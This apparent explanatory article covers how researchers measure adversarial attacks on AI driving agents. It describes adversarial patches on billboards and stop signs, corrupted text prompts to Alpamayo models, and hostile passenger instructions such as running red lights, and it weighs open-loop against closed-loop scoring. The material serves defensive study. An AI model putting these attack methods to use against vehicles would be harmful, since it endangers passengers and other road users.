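# Measuring attacks on driving agents that have safety layers

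## Driving agents, attacks on them, and safety layers

A driving agent is the program that turns sensor data, a route and any instructions into steering, throttle and brake. It contains one or more learned models, which are neural networks trained on examples of driving, surrounded by ordinary code. An attack on a driving agent is a deliberate change to its inputs, meant to make the vehicle drive badly. Security researchers have shown many times that such a change can make a learned model misread a road scene. A misreading does not necessarily make the car hit something, break a traffic rule or stop in the middle of the road, because the surrounding code can often limit, replace or block the model's driving command. A safety layer is any component outside the learned model that can do this.

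### From the camera to the wheels

*SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving agent that accepts commands from a passenger. The agent receives a camera image, the car's current speed, and directions, given either as the next two GPS points on the route or as a short command such as "turn left". An image encoder converts the image into 512 tokens, which are lists of numbers that a language model can process alongside words. The language model writes a short comment on what the car should do next and why, then produces two sets of waypoints, which are points on the road ahead for the car to pass through. One set has a point for every quarter of a second, which determines the speed, and the other has a point for every metre, which determines the path.

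The agent calculates a target speed and a target angle from the waypoints, and two PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controllers convert these targets into acceleration and steering. Each controller adds three terms, based on the current gap between the target and actual values, the gap accumulated over time, and how fast the gap is changing. After the car moves, the camera takes another picture and the cycle repeats.

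Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, catalogued nine agents with public code. Six produce waypoints, and three produce only steering, throttle and brake values. The difference matters for safety because a program can check waypoints against lane edges, other vehicles and the planned route before the car follows them. A bare steering value is much harder to constrain or interpret, as Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*.

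SimLingo is a vision-language-action model, a network that processes images and text together and outputs a driving action. A vision-language model outputs text, which other code must turn into driving. According to *Vega* (2026), an ordinary driving model predicts the current action from past and present images and the car's past actions, while an instruction-based model also takes the user's current instruction. The language part often adds an output too. For example, NVIDIA's Alpamayo takes camera images, a text prompt and the car's recent path, and returns readable reasoning along with a trajectory, according to *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026).

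*Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes single-system designs, in which the language model outputs the driving action, from dual-system designs, in which it only guides a separate planner. The planner computes the motion and can enforce physical and safety constraints as it does so.

Language also introduces faults. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), another survey, warns that these models may report objects that do not exist or misinterpret traffic, causing the car to brake needlessly or fail to detect a pedestrian. The written reasoning is also a poor guide to the driving. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) corrupted the text input of two Alpamayo models. The reasoning often changed while the path did not, and sometimes the path changed a great deal while the reasoning stayed nearly the same. Measuring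 only changes in the reasoning therefore reveals little about the driving command, and even less about whether the car would crash.

Some designs check the passenger's instruction before the car acts on it. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a taxi in which a language model reduces every request to "drive faster", "drive more carefully" or "stop", and asks the passenger to confirm. SimLingo has a mode in which the model is meant to reject unsafe instructions. Neither is a safety layer in the sense above. The taxi's confirmation step applies only to the request, not to the driving command. SimLingo's refusal is learned by the driving model, so an attack that misleads the model could also make its refusals unreliable.

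### Kinds of attack

Many attacks alter an object in the scene. Wong and colleagues assume an attacker who prints a pattern and fixes it to a road, a sign or a building. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) put their patterns on advertising panels, one at a bus shelter and one beside a highway. The pattern reaches the agent through the camera, and the attacker never touches the car.

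Other attacks alter the sensor signals. The method in *STA* (2026) delays the agent's inputs, so it responds to the road as it was a moment earlier. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) studies what happens when cars share sensor data with each other and some of that data is false.

Language models have made text a third target for attacks. Teymoorianfard and colleagues changed capital letters, scrambled words and introduced misspellings without changing the meaning, much as a poor speech-to-text system might. *SafeDriveVLA* (2026) tests fifteen hostile instructions, including orders to accelerate through a red light and not to yield to an oncoming vehicle. The two experiments test for different failures. A misspelling that changes the path has misled the model, but if the car runs a red light because the passenger told it to, the model processed the instruction correctly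 and the fault is that nothing stopped the car.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's internal parameters, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs. Which outputs a black-box attacker sees also varies. The attacker in *ReasonBreak* sees both the reasoning and the planned path, but the one in *STA* sees only the action.

Both terms usually describe knowledge of the model alone. Wong and colleagues give their attacker full access to the network that processes camera images, but no access to the controller, the rules or the other sensors. This attacker is "white-box" but knows nothing about the car's safety layers. Wong and colleagues argue that threat models, which state what an attacker can know and do, should also cover the rest of the agent. This seems right, because stopping an attacker who has not planned for a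 safety layer is little evidence that the layer would stop one who has.

### What stands between the model and the road

Guan and colleagues describe several kinds of safety layer. A monitor can reject a plan that leaves the drivable area or exceeds the speed limit. A shield checks each command against explicit rules, such as those for traffic lights and lane boundaries, and replaces any command that would break a rule with a safe one. Emergency braking takes over when a collision is close, and a fallback planner can brake or hold the lane when the system's confidence is low. Any of these layers can leave the car frozen in place if it is too strict, or filter very little if it is too lenient.

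How well a safety layer works under attack depends heavily on where it gets its information. *AlpaSafe* (Wang, Guo and Shi, 2026) puts a small learned selector between Alpamayo's proposals and the car. For each of Alpamayo's eight candidate trajectories, the selector estimates the risk of collision and the risk of leaving the road. It discards a candidate if another has a lower risk of one kind and no higher risk of the other, then picks the highest-scoring trajectory that remains. On 525 simulated scenes without an attacker, the selector reduced the rate of at-fault collisions and road departures from 6.41% under Alpamayo's default choice to 4.93%.

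That improves ordinary driving, but the improvement may not hold under attack. The selector relies on Alpamayo's internal representation of the scene, so an attack that corrupts the representation could also corrupt the selector's choice. A layer that uses a source the attacker has not altered is less vulnerable to this. The selector also has no fallback, so it picks one of the eight even if all of them are dangerous.

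### Simulators, open loop and closed loop

Much of the research on these attacks uses CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving. The CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition, gives agents a standard interface for reading simulated sensors and sending driving commands. In *AD²* (2026), a study of attacks on CARLA agents, the simulator advances in steps of 0.05 seconds and waits for the agent's response before computing the next step. The test therefore does not measure the danger of a slow model sending commands too late.

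A drive in the simulator is a closed-loop evaluation, in which each action changes the next observation. If the car drifts left, the next image shows the road from further left, and the agent can correct the error or make it worse. In open-loop evaluation, a researcher feeds recorded data to the agent and scores its outputs, which do not affect what it receives next. Open-loop tests are fast and easy to repeat, but they cannot show whether the agent recovers from its own mistakes. They also usually score the predicted path before a controller or safety layer has acted on it.

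Open-loop and closed-loop tests can give very different results. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) compares several sets of hostile traffic scenes as extra training data for driving models. One set gave the DiffusionDrive model its lowest collision rate on an open-loop test. In closed loop, the model trained on that set had a collision rate of 38.8%, slightly worse than the original model's 37.5%.

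### From a misled model to harm

Five events lie between an attack and its consequences on the road:

1. **The attack misleads the model.** Its output differs from what it would have been without the attack.
2. **The command changes.** The steering, throttle or brake value that reaches the vehicle, after any safety layer has acted, is different.
3. **The vehicle deviates** from the path or speed it would otherwise have had.
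4. **A hazard arises.** The deviation puts the car on course for a collision or a rule violation, or brings it to a halt where it should be moving.
5. **Harm occurs**, in the form of a collision, a broken traffic rule or a journey that stalls.

An attack can fail at any point in this chain. For example, a printed pattern that an attacker has placed on a straight road might make the model produce waypoints that bend left, into the oncoming lane. The agent also has a route-following rule, which compares the direction of the waypoints with the direction of the next GPS point on the route, which is straight ahead. The two directions differ by more than the rule allows, so the agent ignores the model's direction and steers for the GPS point, and the car stays in its lane. Wong and colleagues observed this kind of cancellation in CARLA. A researcher who scored the waypoints would record a successful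 attack, while one who counted lane violations on the same drive would record a failure.

The rule works here because the pattern alters the camera image but not the GPS signal. But the rule only checks direction, so it doesn't protect against a pattern that makes the model brake. It also might not trigger when the route goes left and the waypoints bend left too early.

A component that nobody designed as a defence can still stop an attack. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested printed patterns meant to hide stop signs from an object detector. The most effective pattern succeeded against the detector 71.2% of the time. When the team simulated the rest of the driving system, with ten runs at each of three speeds from 25 to 35 miles per hour, the car never crossed the stop line. The patterns worked poorly at the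 distances that mattered for braking. At 30 miles per hour the car needs about 15 metres to brake, and with one of the patterns in place the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. The software that follows objects from one frame to the next was therefore already tracking the sign before the car had to brake.

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) gives this result as a reason for closed-loop tests on physical hardware. The result is not generally reassuring, though, because when the team that obtained it redesigned the attack with the whole driving system in mind, the violation rate rose by around 70%. A success rate against the model therefore can't be converted into an expected number of violations by applying a fixed discount.

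An attack can also create a hazard without causing a collision. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* reports that, in closed-loop CARLA tests, false shared data delayed braking for a stopped vehicle in 4 of 10 cases. The time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed, fell from 2.6 seconds to below 1.5 seconds. Whether this hazard leads to a collision depends on how hard the car can still brake and whether another safety layer intervenes.

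Published success rates refer to different links, as these examples show.

| Study | What the attack alters | What the researchers counted | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernandez and colleagues | Advertising panel | Frames in which the model recommends the unsafe action: 73.5–76.0%, against 3.8–6.3% without the attack | Model misled |
| Teymoorianfard and colleagues | Text input | Simulated drives with a sustained extra deviation from the reference path: up to 72% | Vehicle deviates |
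| *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* | Data shared between cars | Roads on which the car brakes without cause: 9 of 12 | Vehicle deviates |
| Wang, Luo and colleagues | Stop sign | Runs in which the car crosses the stop line: none with the earlier attacks | Harm |
| *STA* | Timing of sensor inputs | Episodes that end in a collision | Harm |

Three of these figures are roughly 75%, but they measure different things. One is a share of video frames, one a share of simulated drives and one a share of roads, and none is a collision rate.

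## Scoring an attack on recorded data and in simulation

The success rates in the table above measure different things because each research team set its own success condition. An attack success rate is the share of trials that meet the attack's stated success condition. That condition need not involve harm. A trial might be one image, one recorded clip or one simulated drive, and the attacker might get one attempt at each trial or a hundred. The same attack on the same model can therefore produce very different rates, so a rate is hard to interpret unless the researchers state the condition, the kind of trial and the number of attempts.

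### Measures for recorded data

In an open-loop test of an attack, researchers feed the same recorded scene to the agent with and without the attack, then compare the outputs. When the output is a path, the usual measure is average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between the predicted path and a reference path. If the paths have n matching points, and d₁ to dₙ are the distances between them, then

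ADE = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

ADE ignores the direction of the error. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a lane 3.4 metres wide has 0.8 metres on each side. If an attack shifts the predicted path 0.8 metres to the left, the wheels reach the lane line. If the attack instead makes the car run 0.8 metres behind its expected position, other drivers would hardly notice. The ADE is 0.8 metres in both cases. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, give a similar example of two paths with about the same displacement error, one smooth and the other with needless hard braking. ADE also leaves out route progress, traffic rules and the car's ability to recover from its own mistakes, as Guan and colleagues point out.

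The measured error also depends on the reference path. If the reference is the path a human drove in the recording, the agent has some error even without an attack, and researchers need to subtract it. If the reference is the agent's own output without the attack, every change counts as an error, including one that brings the car closer to the human's path.

Another measure places the predicted path in the recorded scene and checks whether the car would hit anyone. NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives, does this for paths four seconds long. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, give the formula for its main score:

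NAVSIM score = no at-fault collision × stays on drivable area × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12

Each term is a score. The first two multiply everything else, so a collision that is the car's fault can reduce the result to zero, however comfortable the ride. This is a much closer measure of harm than ADE, but the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does, even when a real driver would have braked.

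Models that produce text need a different kind of score. The simplest is how often the model recommends an unsafe action, which Fernandez and colleagues counted for their advertising panels. Teymoorianfard and colleagues use a language model as an evaluator to compare the driving model's reasoning with and without the attack. The evaluator divides each comment into an object, a relation, an implication and a plan. In "slow down to keep distance to the lead vehicle", these are the lead vehicle, the distance to it, a risk of collision, and slowing down. The evaluator scores each part from 0 (same meaning) to 1 (completely different). Two further measures record whether the reasoning became much longer or disappeared, regardless of its meaning.

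These scores measure only change in the model's output, so an attack that happened to correct a wrong comment would count as a success.

### Why researchers use recordings

A closed-loop evaluation in CARLA takes hours per model, according to Wang, Jiang and colleagues, and one model's driving score can vary by about 5 points between runs that differ only in random seed. A recorded scene is much quicker to score and stays the same every time, so researchers can change one feature of an attack and see what difference it makes.

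Teymoorianfard and colleagues did this with the text input of Alpamayo 1. When they corrupted a prompt of 12 tokens, the attack on the path succeeded in 15.4% of scenes. The rate rose to 33.6% with the model's usual 29 tokens and to 53.0% with 51 tokens, probably because a longer text gives the attacker more places to introduce errors. Correctly spelled hostile instructions did not increase the path error (0.84–0.88 metres, against 0.93 metres with a neutral prompt), which suggests that the attack worked because of the corrupted spelling and not because of the hostile meaning.

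With a recording, a researcher can also try a hundred versions of a sentence on the same scene and keep the most damaging one. An attacker on the road can't do this, because the car moves on before they can try them all. The result therefore estimates how far someone could manipulate the model, not how often a real attack would work. Teymoorianfard and colleagues call their open-loop rate an upper bound. The bound applies only to the search they ran, since the rate rose with the number of attempts and a better search might find more successful attacks.

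An open-loop result can also make a poor model look robust. Wang, Jiang and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues, who trained a simple network that received only the car's own speed and acceleration. It matched the best displacement errors on nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives. With no information about the road, this network would drive very badly, but it would get a perfect result in an open-loop test of a camera attack because no printed pattern could change its output.

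### What feedback adds

In closed loop, the agent has to drive on from wherever its last error left the car, and a small drift can grow until the car leaves the road. Driving models are often bad at steering back. Yang and colleagues explain that most of them learn by imitating recorded human drivers, who rarely drift far enough to need a recovery. A model that has drifted may therefore face a situation it has hardly seen in training, and its next output is more likely to be wrong as well. One remedy is to let the model drive, have a stronger planner label the situations it gets into, and train the model on those. An open-loop test can't measure whether this has worked, because the recording always returns the car to the human's position.

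An attacker can deliberately push a car into an unfamiliar situation that may outlast the attack. A pattern on a billboard may be visible for only a second, but if the car is halfway into the next lane by then, the model has to recover on its own. Feedback can also protect the car, because a pattern that works from 20 metres may stop working at 10, leaving the agent time to correct its course.

Other road users respond too. Wang, Jiang and colleagues describe a car that changes lanes just in front of another vehicle. In NAVSIM the other vehicle carries on as recorded, so the manoeuvre may look safe. In a simulator with reactive traffic, the other driver may brake or swerve and cause a new hazard. A very cautious car scores well for keeping its distance from recorded traffic, but may never find a gap in reactive traffic.

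The length of the test also matters. A car that drives slightly too slowly loses little in a four-second test, but on a full route it might miss a green light, wait through the red, fall behind schedule and run out of time. Wang, Jiang and colleagues call this the snowball effect and say it may explain the gap between the two kinds of test, though they did not run an experiment to confirm it.

### Do open-loop scores predict driving?

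Wang, Jiang and colleagues collected published results for 15 driving methods to see how well open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving. The closed-loop results come from Bench2Drive, which tests agents on 220 short CARLA routes with 44 kinds of traffic situation. Its driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions. They compared the open-loop and closed-loop rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ (rho), which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when they are reversed and about 0 when they are unrelated.

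Displacement error (ADE) was almost useless for predicting driving score. A good predictor would have a ρ close to −1, because smaller errors should go with higher scores. The reported ρ across seven methods is −0.36, with a p-value of 0.43, so a correlation this strong could easily arise by chance. Recalculating ρ from the seven published pairs of values gives about −0.14. Even this weak relationship depends on one old method, TCP, which came last on both measures. Without TCP, the other six methods give about +0.37, meaning that larger errors went with slightly better driving. Seven methods are too few to support any of these values firmly, but none is close to −1.

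The NAVSIM score correlated much more strongly with the driving score than displacement error did, with ρ = 0.90 across eight methods (p = 0.002). The two correlations aren't strictly comparable, because they cover different sets of methods and use different versions of the driving score. Hydra-NeXt, for example, scores 65.9 in the version used for displacement error and 73.9 in the version used for the NAVSIM score.

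| Method | NAVSIM score | No at-fault collision | Progress | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 |

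SafeDrive is the main exception. It ranks third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed loop, even though it has the best scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area and time to collision. Wang, Jiang and colleagues attribute the lower rank to excessive caution, which they say helps SafeDrive avoid danger and score well on NAVSIM but leads to penalties in CARLA for driving too slowly and running out of time.

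This explanation doesn't fit the data very well. The version of the driving score used in this comparison has no penalty for slow driving and a more generous time limit. SafeDrive also makes more progress on NAVSIM (84.3) than VADv2 (82.3) and Hydra-NeXt (81.8), which both beat it in closed loop. It could still be getting stuck behind traffic that reacts to it, which would not show up on NAVSIM. Or something may go wrong when the agent converts its path into steering and braking, a step that NAVSIM skips. Random variation probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since SafeDrive trails the two methods by 7 and 9 points and the typical variation is about 5.

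Among the parts of the NAVSIM score, progress has a correlation of 0.83 with the driving score, but avoiding collisions has only 0.45. The lower correlation does not mean that collisions are unimportant, because all eight methods score between 97.8 and 99.5 for avoiding them, which leaves little variation to correlate with the driving score.

Scores for text answers correlate less strongly with driving performance than the NAVSIM score does. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) tests 15 vision-language models on questions about recorded road scenes and then has them drive in 100 simulated scenarios. The correlation with closed-loop driving was 0.66 for questions about what is in the scene, 0.60 for questions that require combining several views or moments, and 0.42 for questions about what will happen next. The best model averaged 12.6 points in the driving test and nine averaged less than 1.3, so these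 correlations mostly reflect differences between models that drove very badly.

A training experiment in the same benchmark shows why an average question score can mislead. Extra training on questions about future behaviour raised one model's average by 7.1 points and its driving score by 3.7. Training on two other kinds of question raised the average by only 0.4 points but the driving score by 4.3. Both scores improved in each case, but the size of the gain in question score was a poor guide to the size of the gain in driving score.

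None of these results involved an attacker, so they are limited evidence about attacks. They compare different agents, whereas an attack study compares one agent with and without the attack. A measure could rank eight agents correctly and still fail to identify which of two attacks on the same agent is more dangerous. The closest evidence is a Waymo result cited by Wang, Jiang and colleagues. Within one family of models, open-loop error and closed-loop failures followed a regular curve as training data and computing power increased, but the relationship did not hold between families. This is encouraging for comparisons within a single model, but the result comes from varying the scale of training, not from tampering with inputs.

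An attacker also chooses inputs for their effect on the score. Ordinary path errors may go with bad driving because both come from a poor understanding of the road. An attack that searches for the largest ADE can break this link by finding inputs that shift the path a long way on an empty road, where nothing is at risk. An effective attack could also push the collision score far below the narrow range observed in the correlation study. The weak correlation of 0.45 therefore isn't a reason to ignore collisions when scoring attacks.

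### One kind of attack, measured both ways

In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard and colleagues measured the same kind of text corruption in open and closed loop. They tested Alpamayo 1, which learned from examples, and Alpamayo 1.5, which was trained further with reinforcement learning (rewarding good outcomes).

For the open-loop test they used 195 recorded samples. They tried up to 100 corrupted versions of the text on each, and stopped when one met the success condition. For the path, the condition uses the excess error:

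excess error = d(attacked path, recorded path) − d(clean path, recorded path)

Here d is the ADE, and the clean path is the model's output without the attack. The attack succeeds if the excess error is greater than 1 metre. For example, if the clean path has an error of 0.9 metres and the attacked path 2.1 metres, the excess is 1.2 metres and the attack succeeds. Subtracting the clean error avoids crediting the attack with mistakes the model would have made anyway, but it can also hide a large change in the path. If the clean path runs 1 metre to the left of the human's path and the attacked path runs 1 metre to the right, the excess is zero, although the attack has moved the path by 2 metres.

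For the closed-loop test they used 50 clips in AlpaSim, a driving simulator from NVIDIA. There was no search. Each time the simulator called the model, the researchers gave it one randomly corrupted version of the text, and the car followed the resulting path. They then compared the car's position at every time step t with its position in a clean run:

excess deviationₜ = d(attacked positionₜ, recorded positionₜ) − d(clean positionₜ, recorded positionₜ)

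The researchers counted an attack as successful if the excess deviation averaged more than 0.5 metres over at least four consecutive time steps. Averaging over the whole drive could have hidden a serious deviation near the end, and counting any single step could have treated a momentary wobble as a success.

The appendix describes a stricter rule, in which the excess deviation must be above 0.5 metres at each of the four steps. For example, excess deviations of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 2.0 metres average 0.575 metres, so they pass the first rule but fail this one. The window length made little difference to the path results. Under the stricter rule, the success rate for Alpamayo 1 was 76% with a window of one step, 72% with four and 68% with eleven.

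| Target of the attack | Alpamayo 1, open loop | Alpamayo 1, closed loop | Alpamayo 1.5, open loop | Alpamayo 1.5, closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 33.6% | 72% | 11.5% | 48% |
| Meaning of the reasoning (main text) | 76.5–88.9% | 48–62% | 42.2–62.6% | 40–44% |
| Meaning of the reasoning (appendix, four-step window) | – | 78–90% | – | 76–82% |

The attack's success rates against Alpamayo 1's path, 33.6% on recorded data and 72% in closed-loop simulation, don't show that feedback doubled its effect, because the two tests differ in almost every way. The threshold for success was 1 metre on recorded data and 0.5 metres in simulation. With the simulation threshold raised to 1 metre, the success rate fell to 58%, and at 3 metres it was 32%. The thresholds also apply to different quantities. ADE is an average over a predicted path, while the closed-loop test measures where the car actually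 is at each moment. At 10 metres per second, a car covers half a metre in a twentieth of a second, so a slight delay can count as a successful attack even if the car stays perfectly in its lane.

The attacker also gets up to 100 attempts at one moment in open loop, but one attempt at each moment in closed loop, where a success anywhere in the drive is enough. If a drive contained 50 independent windows and each had a 2% chance of meeting the condition, 64% of drives would count as successes. Real windows overlap and are not independent, but longer drives still give an attack more opportunities.

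Repeated attempts raise a similar problem in open loop. If each corrupted text had a 0.4% chance of producing a large enough error, 100 independent attempts would succeed about a third of the time, close to the rate the researchers found. The chance probably wasn't this low and uniform, because the successful attacks would then have needed about 47 attempts on average, and they needed 18.6. Some scenes must be much easier to attack than others. Still, a model's output may vary even when its input doesn't, and the researchers report no control in which they send the clean text 100 times. The closed-loop test lacks a similar control. Comparing two clean runs by the same rule would show how much of the 72% could come from random variation in the simulator.

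It's unclear whether feedback made Alpamayo 1's reasoning harder to manipulate, because the paper's main text and appendix give different closed-loop results. In open loop, attacks on the reasoning as a whole succeeded about 84% of the time. The main text gives a success rate of 48–62% of closed-loop drives, depending on which part of the reasoning the attack targeted, which would be a fall. The appendix gives 78–90% with the standard four-step window, including 86% for the reasoning as a whole, which would mean no fall. The appendix figures drop to 48–58% only when the change has to last eleven steps.

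The appendix also shows that changes in the meaning of the reasoning often lasted. In 98% of Alpamayo 1's drives, the reasoning as a whole changed enough to count in at least one step, and in half of the drives the change lasted eleven steps. Increases in length were much more intermittent, appearing in at least one step in 44% of drives but lasting four steps in only 8%.

### Collisions in the same experiment

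An attack can have a high success rate without raising the collision rate. The attack on Alpamayo 1's reasoning succeeded 84% of the time, but in open loop, successful attacks slightly lowered the collision rate of the predicted paths, from about 8.6% to 7.7%. Successful attacks on the path raised the rate from about 9.8% to 15.6% for Alpamayo 1 and from zero to 10.7% for Alpamayo 1.5.

These rates cover only the samples in which the attack succeeded. For Alpamayo 1, that is about a third of the 195 samples, so the 5.8-point increase among them is roughly 2 points across all samples, assuming that failed attacks changed nothing. Reporting only the larger figure would exaggerate the average effect.

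In closed loop, successful attacks added three or four collisions for Alpamayo 1. With 50 clips, a success rate of 72% means that 36 drives met the path condition, so most attacks counted as successful did not cause a new collision. Chance could also explain much of an increase this small. For both models, cars that left the road or entered the wrong lane did so an average of 0.4 to 1.3 seconds earlier under attack.

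Alpamayo 1.5 shows why attacked runs need to be compared with clean ones. It left the road so often without an attack that some attacked runs had fewer such incidents than the clean runs. Teymoorianfard and colleagues reasonably decline to treat this as a benefit. Disturbing the path of a car that is already heading off the road may keep it on the road, but this effect is not one to rely on.

An attack can also cause harm without meeting the success condition at the time. In the six of Alpamayo 1's attacked drives where the car left the road, the excess deviation in the moments just before the incident averaged only 0.03 metres, and none of the six met the path condition in those moments. The sample is tiny, and the analysis can't establish what caused each incident. But looking for harm only in drives that meet the success condition could miss cases like these.

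### The text-cleaning defence

Teymoorianfard and colleagues also tested a defence that cleans the text before it reaches the model. It converts everything to lower case, removes symbols and extra spaces, replaces each misspelled word with the closest match from a short list, and restores basic formatting. It uses fixed rules and adds almost no delay.

With the defence, the success rate of attacks on the overall meaning of Alpamayo 1's reasoning fell from 83.6% to 42.8%. The starting figure is the open-loop rate, and the researchers give no closed-loop results or collision rates for the defence. This is a serious limitation because the same open-loop attacks on reasoning had not increased collisions, so halving their success rate may have no effect on safety. The defence also weakened attacks on the path, but the researchers did not test whether it would prevent any of the additional collisions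 in simulation.

It's also surprising that so many attacks still succeeded, since the model would have received its normal input if the cleaner had restored the original text perfectly. The remaining 42.8% could come from words that the cleaner corrected wrongly or from ordinary variation in the model's output. Running the model repeatedly on the same clean text would help separate the two.

The cleaner changes the model's input but has no control over the driving command, so it is not a safety layer. It also targets only one kind of corruption. The researchers acknowledge that it doesn't handle attacks through the camera, changes in meaning, or an attacker who adapts to the cleaner. For example, an attacker who knew the word list could look for misspellings that the cleaner would turn into the wrong word.

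### Do component tests exaggerate the danger?

Many security researchers have argued that tests of a single model make attacks look more dangerous than they are. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 53 papers on attacks and defences for self-driving cars. It distinguishes component-level tests, which score only the model under attack, from system-level tests, which score how the vehicle drives with the rest of its software running and feedback in place. Of the 63 attacks and defences it counted, 74.6% had only component-level tests. Only 7.4% of attacks on camera-based object detection, the most popular target, had a system-level test, whereas every attack in drone security research had one.

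The survey mostly covers work from 2017 to 2021, so these percentages don't describe current practice, but the problem it identifies is still relevant. Shen and colleagues cite an estimate that an attack could fool an object detector in up to 98% of frames and still not affect tracking. A tracker keeps tracking an object for a while after the detector loses it, so a few successful detections can be enough to maintain the track.

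They then tested this themselves with three published attacks that hide stop signs. They simulated an approach to a junction at five speeds from 10 to 30 miles per hour, in three kinds of light and three kinds of weather, for 45 combinations in total. All three attacks worked very well at the component level. ShapeShifter hid the sign in over 90% of frames within 10 metres. At 10 miles per hour, the other two hid it in every frame of their best 50-frame series.

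The cars nearly always obeyed the sign anyway. Two of the attacks caused no violations in any of the 45 combinations, and ShapeShifter caused them only at 10 miles per hour. The cars stopped because the tracker kept the sign in memory after the detector saw it from further away, before the attack became effective. At 10 miles per hour the car took longer to reach the junction, so ShapeShifter could hide the sign for more frames in a row and the tracker eventually deleted it. The later stop-sign experiment by Wang, Luo and colleagues agrees with this, but the two teams share several members, so the results are not fully independent.

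Other researchers worry that component tests miss harm. Yang and colleagues emphasise that small errors can accumulate in closed loop, and the argument about the snowball effect is a version of this. In six drives in *ReasonBreak*, the car left the road with hardly any excess deviation beforehand, which is consistent with this concern but is weak evidence for it.

The two views are compatible because they concern errors of different duration in different kinds of agent. A tracker or a smoothing filter can absorb an error that lasts a few frames. If the error outlasts the tracker's memory, or moves the car somewhere from which the model can't recover, the harm can be greater than any single frame shows. ShapeShifter went from one case to the other when the car slowed down.

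The evidence for the two views also comes from different system designs. Of the 54 attacks in the survey, 50 targeted modular systems, which have separate programs for detection, tracking and planning. Alpamayo is a single model, so it has no separate tracker that could keep a stop sign in memory after the camera model stops detecting it. Results from modular systems may therefore understate the danger of attacks on newer agents. However, *ReasonBreak* corrupted the text at every call to the model, whereas a real attacker might manage this for only a few seconds. An experiment that stopped the attack partway through each drive would show whether the car recovers.

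## How CARLA scores a drive under attack

A closed-loop test needs a rule for turning a whole drive into a result. Researchers who use CARLA often take this rule from the CARLA Leaderboard, whose code runs the drive, records infractions (collisions and driving-rule violations) and calculates a driving score. The score was designed to compare agents in a competition. In an attack study, it can rank a car that crashed above one that stopped safely.

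### What happens during a run

The agent receives a route as a list of points with commands such as "turn left at the intersection". Neighbouring points can be hundreds of metres apart, so the agent has to find its own way between them. The Leaderboard code puts the car at the start of the route, fits its sensors, and adds other vehicles and pedestrians at random locations (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and Tonella, *PCLA*, 2025).

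When the car reaches certain places, the code triggers a scenario, a scripted traffic situation such as a merge, a roundabout or an approaching emergency vehicle. An attack that stops the car early or sends it the wrong way can keep it from triggering later scenarios, so the clean run may include dangers that the attacked run does not.

A run normally ends at the destination. According to the CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the code ends it early if the car strays more than 30 metres from the route, takes no action for 180 simulated seconds, or runs out of time. In these cases, the car still gets credit for the share of the route it completed and receives no extra penalty for ending early. An error in the agent's code also ends the run, so researchers need to check whether a software fault caused a failed drive. If a scenario could block the car forever,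 the code releases the car after four minutes and records a penalty.

At the end of each route, the code writes a log of the infractions, the scores and the reason the run ended. In the CARLA Leaderboard's sample log, a car runs a red light and then leaves its route after completing 25.4% of 531 metres. The log gives the coordinates of both events, so a researcher studying an attack can check whether an infraction happened near the attacker's billboard or several streets before it. The sample's scores are less useful, because the penalty of 0.8 matches a missed stop sign, not a red light.

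### The driving score

The driving score for a route is the percentage of the route completed, R, multiplied by an infraction penalty, P:

driving score = R × P

P starts at 1 and falls with each infraction. A clean, complete drive therefore scores 100. The formula for P depends on the version of the Leaderboard. In version 2.0, each kind of infraction has a factor, and the code multiplies by that factor every time the infraction occurs:

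P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

Here m is the number of infractions. Version 2.1, which the organisers introduced in March 2025, gives each kind of infraction a coefficient c and adds these up over all the infractions:

P = 1 / (1 + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ)

The table uses the factors in the CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* and the coefficients in the 2.1 criteria. The scores are for a car that completes the route with either one infraction or three of the same kind, and no others.

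| Infraction | Factor (2.0) | Coefficient (2.1) | One: 2.0 | One: 2.1 | Three: 2.0 | Three: 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 12.5 | 25.0 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 60.0 | 58.8 | 21.6 | 32.3 |
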